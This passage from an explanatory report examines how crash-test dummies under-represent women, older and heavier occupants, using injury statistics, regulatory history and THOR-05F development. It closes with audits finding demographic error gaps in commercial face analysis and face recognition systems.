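A coding error once hid much of this pattern. A 2023 version of the analysis left people with no injury to a body part out of the model for that part, so it compared people who had a moderate or worse head injury, for example, only with people who had minor head injuries. Women had higher odds of injury in roughly half of the body regions, and men in the other half. After the team corrected the error and made some other changes, the estimates shifted towards higher odds for women.

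### An odds ratio is not a percentage of risk

All of Craig and colleagues' main results are odds ratios. NHTSA's press release presented them as risks: 46 percent higher for women in frontal crashes, 55 percent in rollovers, 62 percent for lower-limb injuries in frontal crashes and 128 percent for the foot and ankle. If $p_0$ is the risk for men, an odds ratio converts to a risk ratio as follows:

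$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{odds ratio}}$$

Using men's raw injury rate of 6.2 percent as $p_0$ lowers the figure for frontal crashes from 46 percent to about 42 percent. For rollovers, where about 13 percent of men had a moderate or worse injury, the figure falls from 55 percent to about 44 percent. The foot and ankle figure hardly changes, because fewer than 1 in 100 men had that injury. These conversions are approximate, but they show that the release overstated the rollover result noticeably and the others only slightly.

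### The narrowing gap in deaths

For deaths, NHTSA's researchers used a method that yields a ratio of risks directly. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, took 255,566 vehicles from the national record of fatal crashes. Each had a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died, and both or neither wore a belt. Because the two people went through the same crash, the passenger serves as a gauge of how violent it was. Among vehicles with male passengers, the comparison for drivers is

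$$R = \frac{r_1}{r_2} = \frac{\text{deaths of female drivers} \,/\, \text{deaths of their male passengers}}{\text{deaths of male drivers} \,/\, \text{deaths of their male passengers}}$$

Suppose 60 female drivers die for every 50 deaths among their male passengers, and 50 male drivers die for every 50 deaths among their male passengers. Then $R$ is 1.2, and women's risk is 20 percent higher than men's. Noh and colleagues combined this comparison with a regression that accounts for the ages of the driver and passenger, then averaged the results for drivers and passengers.

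| Model years | Vehicles in the sample | Women's fatality risk relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 248,459 | 18.3 percent higher (± 1.2) |
| 2010–2020 | 7,107 | 6.3 percent higher (± 5.4) |
| 2015–2020 | 2,182 | 2.9 percent higher (± 9.8) |

The fall from 18.3 to 6.3 percent is statistically significant. The 2.9 percent figure for the newest cars is much less certain, since its margin runs from a 6.9 percent lower risk for women to a 12.7 percent higher one. People often quote the figure without that margin. NHTSA's press release gave it as the gap in the newest cars, and *Sex-related disparities in vehicle crash injury and hemodynamics* (2024) cites it to show that women still face a higher risk. The data are too sparse to show either a remaining gap or equality. If the margin keeps shrinking with the square root of the sample size, as it does between the last two rows, distinguishing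 a 2.9 percent difference from zero would take about 25,000 vehicles.

The 17 percent in the Consumer Reports article comes from a 2013 NHTSA analysis of vehicles from model years 1960 to 2011. It is a sound historical average but a poor guide to the risk in a new car, because 78 percent of those vehicles had no air bags. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found a larger difference among younger adults, with women in their 20s to 40s about 20 percent more likely to die than men of the same age in matched crashes. Their data run from 1975 to 2020, so older cars strongly affect that result too.

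The gap has not closed equally in every kind of crash. Noh and colleagues estimated that when a car was struck on the occupant's own side, women's risk was at least 20 percent higher than men's with every type of protection they examined.

Craig and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly lower odds of death for women, with an odds ratio of 0.89 in front, side and rear impacts combined, though the interval of 0.74 to 1.06 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from who is in the sample. The odds ratio rose to 0.99 when they kept only vehicles in which someone had died, and to 1.12 when they also required a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died. That last figure means 12 percent higher odds, which isn't directly comparable to the 13.5 percent higher risk that Noh and colleagues found for crashes since 2000. More than half the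 people in such a sample died, so the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk.

### Age, weight and height

Age affects injury risk far more than sex does. Craig and colleagues compared people aged 65 and over with those aged 13 to 24 in front, side and rear impacts. The older group had about 5 times the odds of a serious or worse injury, 8 times the odds of death and 10 times the odds of a moderate or worse chest injury. The difference was significant for all 25 kinds of injury. In the 2013 analysis, the risk of death rose by an average of 3.11 percent with each year of age. If that increase compounds, being a woman added about as much risk as being five years older.

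The two effects also interact. NHTSA concluded in 2013 that young women are more fragile than young men, but that older women are less frail than men their age. Noh and colleagues likewise found that women's disadvantage was largest among the youngest occupants in most generations of safety equipment. Among drivers 65 and over, women had a lower risk than men. A single result for all women therefore doesn't describe a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old well.

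According to NHTSA's summary of the 2026 results, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more was often associated with significantly higher injury risk, especially in frontal crashes. No dummy in the US government's tests represented adults in this BMI range. Height had no significant association with injury in 86 percent of the cases examined.

Craig and colleagues compared women with men in the same height and body mass groups and still found a difference in injury risk. A male dummy that is only scaled down might therefore miss part of what puts women at risk. This conclusion is tentative because height was missing for 35 percent of people and the height groups were broad. Standing height is also a poor guide to how close someone sits to the wheel.

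### Two car seats and their injury records

The most direct evidence about the choice of dummy comes from low-speed rear impacts, which can cause whiplash, an injury to the soft tissues of the neck. The standard rear-impact tests use an average male dummy, which is about the size of a woman in the top tenth for height and weight. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) tested seats from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4 at 16 km/h with an average male dummy and an average female one. They chose these two seats because injury records showed that the seats protected men's and women's necks differently. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one sex do not adequately predict the response of the other.

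Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, ran six sled tests on the Saab seat under Euro NCAP's whiplash procedure. The seat's head restraint is designed to reduce whiplash, and in real crashes it had lowered men's risk more than women's. The tests used a prototype dummy of an average woman and the standard dummy of an average man. Both dummies touched the head restraint early and stayed well below the recommended limit of 15 m²/s² on the usual neck injury criterion. But on a related measure of the neck being pushed forward, the female dummy's values were almost twice the male's. The researchers suggest that the restraint may shove an average woman's head forward.

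If the researchers are right, adding a female dummy to the standard test would not have exposed the problem, because the female dummy passed. The testers also needed to measure the forward movement. The result makes it plausible that a seat can pass a male-only test while protecting women less well. It does not show how common such seats are, because the researchers picked two designs with a known difference, and the Saab seats dated from 1998 to 2002. Seats that protect both sexes equally would make a valuable comparison, since a useful female dummy should show no warning in them.

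### Separating the possible causes

In its press release, NHTSA presented the 2026 injury results as confirming the need for a new female dummy. Craig and colleagues were more careful, writing that they had not tried to identify the causes of the differences or suggest remedies. Several causes are plausible, and they can act together.

**Car choice and crash type.** Better test dummies would not change the differences in what women and men drive or the crashes they have. In the IIHS data, about 70 percent of the women crashed in cars, compared with 60 percent of the men. More than 20 percent of the men crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the women. In front-to-side and front-to-rear collisions, men were more often driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is at lower risk. In Craig and colleagues' weighted data, 39 percent of women were in the lighter of two colliding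 vehicles, compared with 32 percent of men.

Researchers call these differences confounding because they make it harder to measure the effect of the body itself. They still matter in an audit of representation, because a woman in a small car hit by a pickup is part of the population at risk, whatever the reason she was in that car. If the tests leave out collisions with heavier vehicles, that gap in coverage affects women more. The remedy would be a different crash test or more compatible vehicles, regardless of which dummy is used.

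Women's odds of leg and ankle injury remain higher after every attempt to make the crashes comparable, including the restriction to compatible ones. Differences in bone, joints or body shape are an obvious possible explanation, but the regressions cannot identify them because the odds ratio for sex reflects any difference between men and women that is missing from the list of variables. Forman said in 2019 that researchers did not yet understand the basic biomechanical factors behind women's higher risk.

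The control variables also make the ratio harder to interpret. Controlling for height and weight removes differences that are part of anatomy. Craig and colleagues also controlled for whether the car's structure intruded into the occupant's space and whether the occupant was trapped or thrown out. These events happen during the crash and may be part of how the injury occurs. If women are trapped more often, adjusting for entrapment hides some of their higher risk. The ratio therefore measures something narrower than how much more dangerous a crash is for women as they are.

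Bose and colleagues suggested that height and preferred posture contribute to women's leg injuries, and that the position of head restraints contributes to whiplash, according to Safety+Health. Seat position plausibly affects air bag injuries too, since moving the seat three inches turned a neck failure into a pass in the Acura tests. But Craig and colleagues' models only record whether a person sat in the driver's seat, the front passenger's seat or the rear, not how far their knees were from the dashboard. Some of the risk that appears to come from anatomy may therefore come from posture, which a test could represent by moving the seat.

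Anatomy and testing can both contribute to the same broken ankle. A woman's ankle may break under less force, and a carmaker that had to measure that force might have designed a footwell that put less of it on the ankle. It is therefore a mistake to subtract the share of injuries due to anatomy and blame the tests for the rest. The relevant comparison is between today's cars and the cars companies would have built if they had also tuned them for women's bodies, which nobody has observed. Cars of the same period faced largely the same tests, so the injury records contain little variation in testing to compare.

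Ankle injuries also show why switching to a female dummy might achieve little on its own. The 2000 air bag rule sets no limit on the dummy's readings below the knee, so even a perfect female dummy could pass with readings that indicate a shattered ankle.

### What the narrowing proves

Women's risk of death relative to men's fell sharply before any advanced female dummy entered the rules, and before the older, scaled-down one could have had much effect. Noh and colleagues estimated that women's risk exceeded men's by 21.6 percent in models from 1990 to 1994, 13.6 percent in those from 1995 to 1999 and 9.7 percent in those from 2000 to 2004, averaged over drivers and front passengers. The scaled-down dummy entered the government's frontal tests in 2003 and its side tests in 2010. In models from 2005 to 2009, the first group built mostly under the new frontal requirements, the gap was 10.0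 percent, no smaller than in the previous group.

General improvements in equipment are a more likely explanation for the early fall. Among belted people in vehicles without air bags, women's risk of death was 21.0 percent higher than men's. The gap was 9.7 percent with two front air bags, and 5.8 percent in vehicles that also had pretensioners, which tighten the belt at the start of a crash, and load limiters, which cap its force on the chest. These groups of vehicles differ in other ways too, so the equipment may not explain the whole drop. Still, women's risk of death fell more than men's, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that safety work built around a male body helps men more than women.

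The reference body may still have made a difference. The gap might have closed sooner with better tests, and some carmakers may have started designing for the small female dummy when the rule came out in 2000, before they had to. Deaths are also the outcome on which women's disadvantage is now smallest. Craig and colleagues compared men's and women's injuries in vehicles from before and after 2009. The gap was smaller in the newer vehicles in 21 of 36 statistical models, but only one of those reductions was significant. Newer vehicles lowered the odds of most injuries, but there is no clear evidence that they narrowed the gap between men and women.

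Scelsi (2026), in *Volvo*, reports more optimistic results from a company study based on 50 years of data. Injury risk fell by 79 percent for men and 88 percent for women, which closed the gap. If the two risks are now equal, those reductions imply that women's risk was once about 75 percent higher. The company credits its research on real crashes. If that is right, a carmaker can look beyond the required dummies and find out who is getting hurt. But Volvo analysed its own cars, and one manufacturer's study can't support the claim in the headline of Volvo Cars' announcement that the research "proves" equal protection.

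To isolate the effect of the reference body, engineers could tune the same car's belts and air bags twice for the same crash, once using only an average male dummy and once using an average female dummy as well. They would then need to compare the two versions using evidence that came from neither dummy, such as cadaver tests or a separately validated human body model. Adding the female dummy would account for any drop in women's injury risk in the second version, and for any rise in men's.

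Road data could allow a larger check. Some car models already met the limits with the small female dummy before the 2000 rule required it, while others failed and had to be changed. If testing with that dummy protects women in particular, the ratio of women's injuries to men's should have fallen more in the models that had to change. There are too few deaths to compare individual models, so the comparison would have to use moderate injuries, including the ankle and neck injuries that matter most here. For neck injuries, researchers could extend the work of Linder and colleagues to dozens of seats, chosen without regard to their injury records. They would use the dummies to predict which seats protect men better than women before checking who was hurt.

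## What have regulators changed in crash testing since 2000?

After the 2000 rule, a small female dummy sat in most of the crash tests that new cars must pass before sale in the United States, but it had a smaller part in the star ratings that buyers see. According to GAO, the dummy sits in the driver's seat in three compliance tests: the full frontal crash, the offset frontal crash (in which only part of the car's front takes the impact) and the side crash into a pole. In the rating tests, it sits in the driver's seat only for the pole crash. For the frontal crash, it sits in the front passenger seat, and a mid-sized male dummy sits in the driver's seat.

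The small female dummy's readings count towards the frontal star rating only in the passenger seat, where there is no steering wheel. A carmaker therefore gets no credit in that rating for protecting small female drivers better than the law requires. NHTSA officials told GAO that the male dummy represented average adults of both sexes, and the female dummy represented smaller adults and older children. They thought this covered a wide range of people without the expense of more tests. GAO replied that women were more likely to drive than they had been over 25 years earlier, when these tests were added to the ratings.

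NHTSA used a better method to choose the driver dummy for the pole test, basing the choice on crash records. In those records, people no taller than 5 feet 4 inches (163 centimetres) suffered a disproportionate share of the serious and fatal injuries on the struck side, so the agency put the small dummy in the driver's seat.

In Europe, Euro NCAP put the small female dummy in the driver's seat in 2015, and a second one in the rear, for a 50 km/h crash into a rigid wall. Its result counted, but the scoring was lenient at first. Ellway and colleagues report that the chest score reached zero only at 42 millimetres of compression, the same threshold as for the mid-sized male dummy. Euro NCAP lowered the threshold to 34 millimetres in 2023. The 2000 US rule lets the same small female dummy pass at 52 millimetres, though that is a legal minimum rather than a rating for buyers.

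### The people GAO found missing

GAO's 2023 review drew on 28 publications and 26 interviews with researchers, carmakers, safety groups and others. Some of its points are therefore expert opinion, but many are facts about the equipment. For instance, the dummies in US government tests had no sensors in the lower legs, where women's excess injuries are concentrated, so the tests could not have revealed those injuries.

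For older people, the tests' main weakness is how they assess the chest. The dummies measure chest compression with a single sensor, and the standards do not tell carmakers exactly where to lay the belt. Placing the belt further from the sensor can lower the reading without protecting the ribs better, which also weakens the incentive to fit belts that spread the load. The US ratings also include no frontal crash at 25 mph (40 km/h) or below, although researchers told GAO that many frontal crashes happen at such speeds and injure older people in particular.

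Child dummies are scaled-down adults, and the injury estimates used with them come from adult men. Researchers regard experiments on children's bodies as taboo, so better data will be hard to get. US regulators use child dummies to test child seats and to check that air bags do not hurt children, but not in any full-vehicle crash test.

NHTSA had known about several of these problems for a long time. In 2002 it acknowledged women's higher risk of leg injury. In 2013 it published a five-year plan for older people, which lapsed in 2018, and suggested a "silver car" rating for older buyers that it never introduced. It also developed its advanced male dummy before the female one. Officials told GAO this was because most people killed in crashes are men and because the instruments were hard to fit into a smaller body. The first reason deserves some scepticism because men's larger share of deaths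 partly reflects their greater exposure, while a crash test measures how well a car protects someone in a crash.

NHTSA published a plan with milestones in 2024, as GAO had recommended. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented, but this means only that the plan exists. No new adult dummy had entered a US government test.

### A dummy designed from women's bodies

The dummy furthest along in development is the THOR-05F (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint), which represents a 5th-percentile woman in frontal crashes. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. Its shape and response come largely from data on women, whereas the older Hybrid III version is mostly a scaled-down male design. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025), it has more than 150 sensors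 and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. They cover the brain, chest, abdomen, pelvis and lower legs.

To see how human the dummy is, engineers hit it and a cadaver in the same way and score the difference. A lower score means a closer match, and NHTSA aims for less than 2. Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA’s THOR-05F Development Update*, give these results:

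| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The improvement is large, and largest in the chest. The target for the upper chest comes from six small female cadavers, but the target for the lower chest is still scaled from data on mid-sized men, as in the old method. These tests also cover one body region at a time, and the full-body sled tests were still under way in January 2026.

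The dummy design nearly failed because of its chest. The prototypes survived six full-vehicle crashes in the front seats, three at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. NHTSA then tested the dummy in the rear seat on a sled, with a speed change of 56 km/h and a belt that had no pretensioner or load limiter. Ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and the testers lost data.

A crash-test dummy's chest that is soft enough to move like a small woman's is hard to make strong enough for repeated crashes. The engineers changed the materials, the geometry and the position of the sensors, then repeated the rear-seat test. This time the distances between the measured points on the ribs all changed by less than 3 millimetres. The chest's score worsened from 1.4 to 1.5, a small and acceptable loss.

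NHTSA then checked whether different dummies and laboratories produced consistent results. Testers ran 19 kinds of impact five times each in each of six series, for a total of 570 tests, using three dummies and four laboratories. For every measurement of interest, the standard deviation was at most 10 percent of the average.

The dummy still lacks a full set of injury criteria. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, describes unfinished work on the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, thigh, shin and ankle. Until researchers link a force on the dummy's ankle to a probability of fracture, regulators cannot use the new ankle sensors to judge whether a footwell is acceptable.

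The companion dummy for side impacts, the WorldSID-05F, is further behind. Its chest did not respond enough like a human chest, and its pelvic bones did not stay properly in place inside the artificial flesh. The first redesigned parts broke, and a manufacturer was making the second set when NHTSA reported to Congress.

### From a published design to a legal requirement

In November 2025 the Department of Transportation released the THOR-05F's specifications. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that carmakers would "soon be required" to test with dummies representative of women. The release itself required nothing of carmakers. Several separate decisions lie between a drawing and a requirement:

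| Step | What it changes | Status of the THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the design | Manufacturers can build the dummy and carmakers can try it | Done in November 2025 |
| Adoption in regulation | The dummy becomes an official test instrument | Needs a proposal and a final rule |
| Use in ratings | Its readings can change a car's stars | NHTSA will consider it after a final rule |
| Use in compliance tests | A car that exceeds the limits cannot go on sale | NHTSA will consider it after a final rule |

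The second step can take years. GAO reported in early 2023 that NHTSA planned to propose adopting the female THOR-05F dummy that year, but the agency was still completing the technical documents in 2025. The male version, the THOR-50M, has also been delayed. NHTSA had worked on it since the 1980s, proposed adopting it in September 2023, and was still considering the comments in 2026. Euro NCAP has used a version of the THOR-50M since 2020.

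U.S. Congress' *She DRIVES Act* (2025), a Senate bill (S. 161), would require the Secretary of Transportation to add both THOR dummies to the regulations within 15 days of enactment. A final rule requiring the THOR-05F would follow within 120 days, and one for the THOR-50M within 180. The deadline for the side-impact dummies is 30 months. The bill also calls for frontal tests with female dummies in every front seat where regulators now test male ones, and for matching changes to the ratings.

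The bill would therefore address where the dummy sits as well as how it is built. Its weak point is the 120-day deadline, because the final rule must include injury criteria for every main body region, including the lower leg, and NHTSA is still running the experiments needed to set those criteria. A rushed rule could reuse limits from the old dummy and lose much of the new one's benefit. But the agency has missed its own dates often enough that some legal deadline seems reasonable.

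The bill has support from both parties. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to Office of Senator Deb Fischer's *Fischer Legislation to Improve Passenger Vehicle Safety Passes Commerce Committee*, and sent it to the full Senate on 31 July 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 161* status page still listed that as the latest action when it was updated on 20 June 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that transportation secretaries from the last two administrations had also backed new crash test rules, yet progress had been slow. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

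NHTSA keeps delaying updates to its safety ratings. In late 2024 it announced updates that would begin with model year 2026, and in September 2025 it postponed them. In August 2026 it proposed a new roadmap running to 2035 (Federal Register document 2026-16735). According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), the proposal would delay new ratings for crash avoidance by a year and updated ratings for crashworthiness, pedestrian protection and the car overall by two years. Comments were due by 16 October 2026.

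In its report to Congress, NHTSA described a strategy to meet or beat the existing roadmap's dates for advanced female dummies. A two-year delay to the crashworthiness ratings makes that goal easier to achieve.

The same proposal would drop the ratings programme's test of whether a side air bag can hurt someone sitting too close to it. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* reports that NHTSA believes this test and a rollover test have achieved their original goals. According to PolicyRisk, the agency also finds that the air bag procedures give results that are hard to reproduce and do not correlate with real injuries. If so, it is difficult to know whether the air bag test achieved its goals.

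### Euro NCAP's grid of sizes and speeds

Euro NCAP began using a much wider set of frontal tests in January 2026. Ellway and colleagues present them in a grid by body size and crash severity.

| Occupant | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large man (95th percentile), driver | None | None | Sled |
| Large man, front passenger | None | Sled | Simulation |
| Mid-sized man (50th percentile), driver | Simulation | Full crash and sled, plus an unscored human body model | None |
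| Mid-sized man, front passenger | Full crash | None | Simulation |
| Small woman (5th percentile), driver | Full crash | None | Two simulations |
| Small woman, front passenger | Simulation | Full crash | Sled |
| Small woman, rear passenger | Full crash | None | None |

Two full crashes fill five of the 21 cells. In the 50 km/h crash, the car collides with a moving trolley that has a deformable front. The dummies represent a mid-sized man in the driver's seat, a small woman beside him, and a six-year-old and a ten-year-old in the back. In the 35 km/h crash, the car hits a deformable barrier across its full width. The dummies represent a small woman in the driver's seat, a mid-sized man beside her, and another small woman in the back.

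The carmaker runs two sled tests. One repeats the 50 km/h crash with a mid-sized man driving and a large man as passenger. The other is deliberately harsh, at 56 km/h with a large man driving and a small woman as passenger. There are also three simulations. One is at 35 km/h, with a mid-sized man driving and a small woman as passenger. The other two are at 56 km/h with a small woman driving, and the passenger is a mid-sized man in one and a large man in the other. Five cells of the grid are covered only by simulation, and eight are empty.

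Each full crash destroys a car, and Ellway and colleagues say this cost led Euro NCAP to cover the remaining variations with sleds and simulations. From 2015, the small female dummy was in the driver's seat for a full crash at 50 km/h. Now it is in the driver's seat for a full crash only at 35 km/h, and the evidence for a small woman driving at higher speed comes from simulations. The change may be worthwhile, since the lower speed covers a large share of real injuries and the old wall test is now a legal requirement anyway. How worthwhile depends on how well Euro NCAP can validate the simulations.

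The grid also affects the final rating more than a published subgroup result would. Frontal tests supply 40 of the 100 points for crash protection: 20 from the 50 km/h crash, 10 from the 35 km/h crash and 10 from the sleds and simulations. Each of the four occupants in the 50 km/h crash is worth five points, which a car can easily make up elsewhere. However, a car cannot earn five stars if a critical body region such as the head, neck or chest scores zero. The overall rating also follows the car's weakest stage, so strong crash avoidance can only partly make up for poor crash protection. Even with these limits, points earned elsewhere can still mask a mediocre result for one occupant.

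Age enters through the chest limits. No dummy in the grid has an old person's body. Instead, Euro NCAP changes the compression at which the score reaches zero, using injury risk at different ages:

| Dummy | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small woman, Hybrid III | 34 mm (age 65) | 34 mm (age 65) | 42 mm (age 45) |
| Mid-sized man, THOR | 54 mm (age 65) | 60 mm (age 45) | No limit set |
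| Large man, Hybrid III | No limit set | 55 mm (age 50) | 55 mm (age 50) |

The figures for different dummies are not comparable because their ribcages differ in stiffness. Within a row, the figures vary with the severity of the crash. Older people are often injured in milder crashes, so Euro NCAP asks for belts gentle enough for a 65-year-old in those crashes and accepts a stronger pull in violent ones.

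When the small female dummy's chest is compressed by 34 millimetres, the risk of a serious chest injury for a 65-year-old is 50 percent. A car can score points at 56 km/h with a higher reading, which would mean more than an even chance of serious injury for an older woman. The limits for the THOR dummy are also partly guesswork. Ellway and colleagues say reliable risk curves did not exist, so Euro NCAP based the original limits largely on the stiffness of the THOR's ribcage compared with the Hybrid III's.

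Euro NCAP is considering the THOR-05F dummy for 2029, when it also plans to start scoring simulations with human body models, including one of an average-sized woman. It also hopes to use EvaRID, a physical dummy of an average woman for rear impacts. EvaRID's designers adapted a male dummy using data on women's bodies and checked the result against tests with volunteers. The first prototypes appeared in 2025. Testers may also vary the seat adjustment and randomly choose the side of impact in side crashes, which would make it harder to tune a car to one known test.

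Another planned change will increase the mass of the trolley in the 50 km/h crash from 1,400 to 1,550 kilograms. The cars Euro NCAP tested averaged 1,453 kilograms in 2012–2018 and 1,803 in 2019–2025, so even the new trolley will be lighter than the average car in the later period. The change may matter to many women because they are more often in the lighter of two colliding cars, and a test with too light a trolley understates that danger.

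### The small woman and the average woman

Even a test with the THOR-05F would not show what happens to an average woman. Jermakian (2022) makes this point in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, arguing against campaigners who want a female dummy in the driver's seat. She is a vice president at IIHS, which uses the mid-sized male dummy as the driver in its frontal ratings. She writes that this dummy weighs about as much as the average American woman and is the best available check that belts and air bags can restrain a typical person of either sex.

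Her claim holds for weight, because the average American woman's weight is more than four fifths of the way from the small female dummy's to the mid-sized male dummy's.

The case for testing extremes is that two well-chosen sizes can vouch for everybody between them. Let $r(s)$ be the injury risk for a person of size $s$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sizes in the test. The argument needs

$$r(s) \le \max\{r(s_1),\, r(s_2)\} \quad \text{whenever } s_1 \le s \le s_2 .$$

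This is true if risk rises steadily with size, falls steadily, or is lowest in the middle. It is false if risk peaks at a size between the two dummies, which could happen if engineers tune a belt for exactly those two bodies.

The condition is plausible for some hazards. A driver's air bag is most dangerous to the person closest to it, so a car that is safe for a very short driver is probably safe for an average one in that respect. IIHS has used a small female dummy in its side crash tests since 2003 because shorter people are more vulnerable to head injury in side crashes.

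Euro NCAP applies the same reasoning to pedestrian tests. Some cars raise the bonnet when they sense that they have struck a person, and Euro NCAP checks this with the pedestrian who is hardest to detect. The child target for automatic braking is instead meant to look like a typical child to cameras and radar, so success with that target does not prove that a car will detect every child.

But the two adult dummies differ in more than size. One has a male pelvis and sits in the middle of the seat track, while the other sits fully forward. An average woman's weight is between theirs, but her hip shape is not, and she may sit in neither position. The standard rear-impact test uses only an average male dummy, so it doesn't cover sizes on both sides of hers. A frontal crash test with a very small dummy would not reveal a problem like that of the Saab seat, which may push an average woman's head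 forward.

Jermakian also doubts that a small female Hybrid III would reveal anything new about leg injuries, and she is probably right about that dummy. Her argument is weaker against the THOR-05F, which has leg and ankle sensors and a shape based on women, though she is right that researchers first have to learn how to interpret its readings. The small dummy is worth adopting for hazards that are most dangerous to small people, but it should not count as evidence about average women's ankles or necks until researchers have compared the two. NHTSA is collecting data on average-sized women, partly to decide whether they need their own dummy.

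### Heavier and older people

None of the dummies now close to adoption represents an obese adult. Euro NCAP's large male dummy adds weight but does not reproduce an obese person's shape. All six carmakers that GAO interviewed said they voluntarily used additional dummies, which may include this one, when developing cars. They did not use the large dummy's sensors to estimate injuries, so this work provides little evidence about how a crash would injure a heavier person.

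Building a dummy that better represents heavier people would be difficult because extra weight can raise or lower the risk of injury. Studies cited by GAO suggest that a seat belt takes longer to engage a heavier body and often fits it badly. But extra tissue can cushion a blow. In one study, heavier men had a lower risk of serious head injury than lighter men, but there was no such reduction among women. Much depends on where a person carries the weight, so using a single "obese dummy" could be almost as misleading as having none.

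Older people have the stronger case for quick action, since their higher risk is well established and regulators can tighten chest limits without waiting for new hardware, as Euro NCAP has done. But crash tests still don't represent older bodies. NHTSA is gathering cadaver data from women aged 70 and over and from obese women to check computer models, so both groups will probably appear in crash tests as simulations long before anyone builds dummies to represent them.

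## Whom have AI vision and medical systems been found to miss?

Developers test an AI vision system on a collection of labelled images, and the people in those images have the same role as the dummies in a crash test. Auditors have found groups that a system serves badly and that its usual tests barely include. These gaps should be easier to fill than those in crash tests, because adding another person to an image collection costs far less than building another dummy. But auditors have also found faults that more images of the affected group would not fix.

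### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two benchmarks, which are test sets that many developers share. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released one of them, IJB-A, in 2015, and its makers intended it to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 people, 59.4 percent were men with lighter skin and only 4.4 percent, or 22 people, were women with darker skin. In the other benchmark, Adience, 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin.

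Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They ran the portraits through three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone in the new test | Everyone, with IJB-A's mix |
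|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

The overall error rates in the last column are calculated by applying each group's measured error rate to IJB-A's mix of people, which cuts each system's rate by more than half. The benchmark has a coverage gap, and reporting a single accuracy figure makes it worse. It is unclear whether the benchmarks misled these three companies, since none of them published results on existing gender benchmarks.

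Some of the African portraits were less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members of parliament, whose portraits were of consistent quality. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, because it can correlate with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

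The companies' systems improved quickly. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17.0 percent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent. Public criticism probably helped, though a company could also have tuned its system to the kind of portrait used in the test.

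Misjudging a stranger's sex seldom endangers anyone, but face recognition, which judges whether two photographs show the same person, can lead to an arrest. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, who may then be unable to unlock a phone. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, which can make an innocent person a suspect.

In 2019 NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It reported that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3.

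NIST still publishes such comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. Each algorithm's threshold for declaring a match produces 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST reports the highest and lowest false match rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares people only with others of the same sex, age band and region, using good portraits.

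These small rates matter because police searches involve many comparisons. If a system compares one photograph with $N$ other people, and each comparison has a false match rate $f$, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N .$$

If a search compares a person with 10,000 others and the false match rate is 3 in 100,000 per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 26 percent. For a group with a rate ten times higher, in a search among 10,000 people from the same group, the chance is 95 percent. Some algorithms do not search by comparing pairs, so testers have to measure their error rates directly.

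NIST's tests cover these groups well. The weakness is more in how results are scored than in who is tested, because a developer who sets the threshold by the overall false match rate can leave one group with far more false matches than another. More varied training data might help, since NIST names under-representation in that data as a possible cause. It would do less for false negatives, which depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera may photograph a very tall person at a bad angle.

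In slides, Grother, of NIST, shows large gains in one developer's accuracy between 2017 and 2026, but warns about old algorithms that are still in use. A good result for a company's newest version is weak evidence about the version a police force bought years ago.

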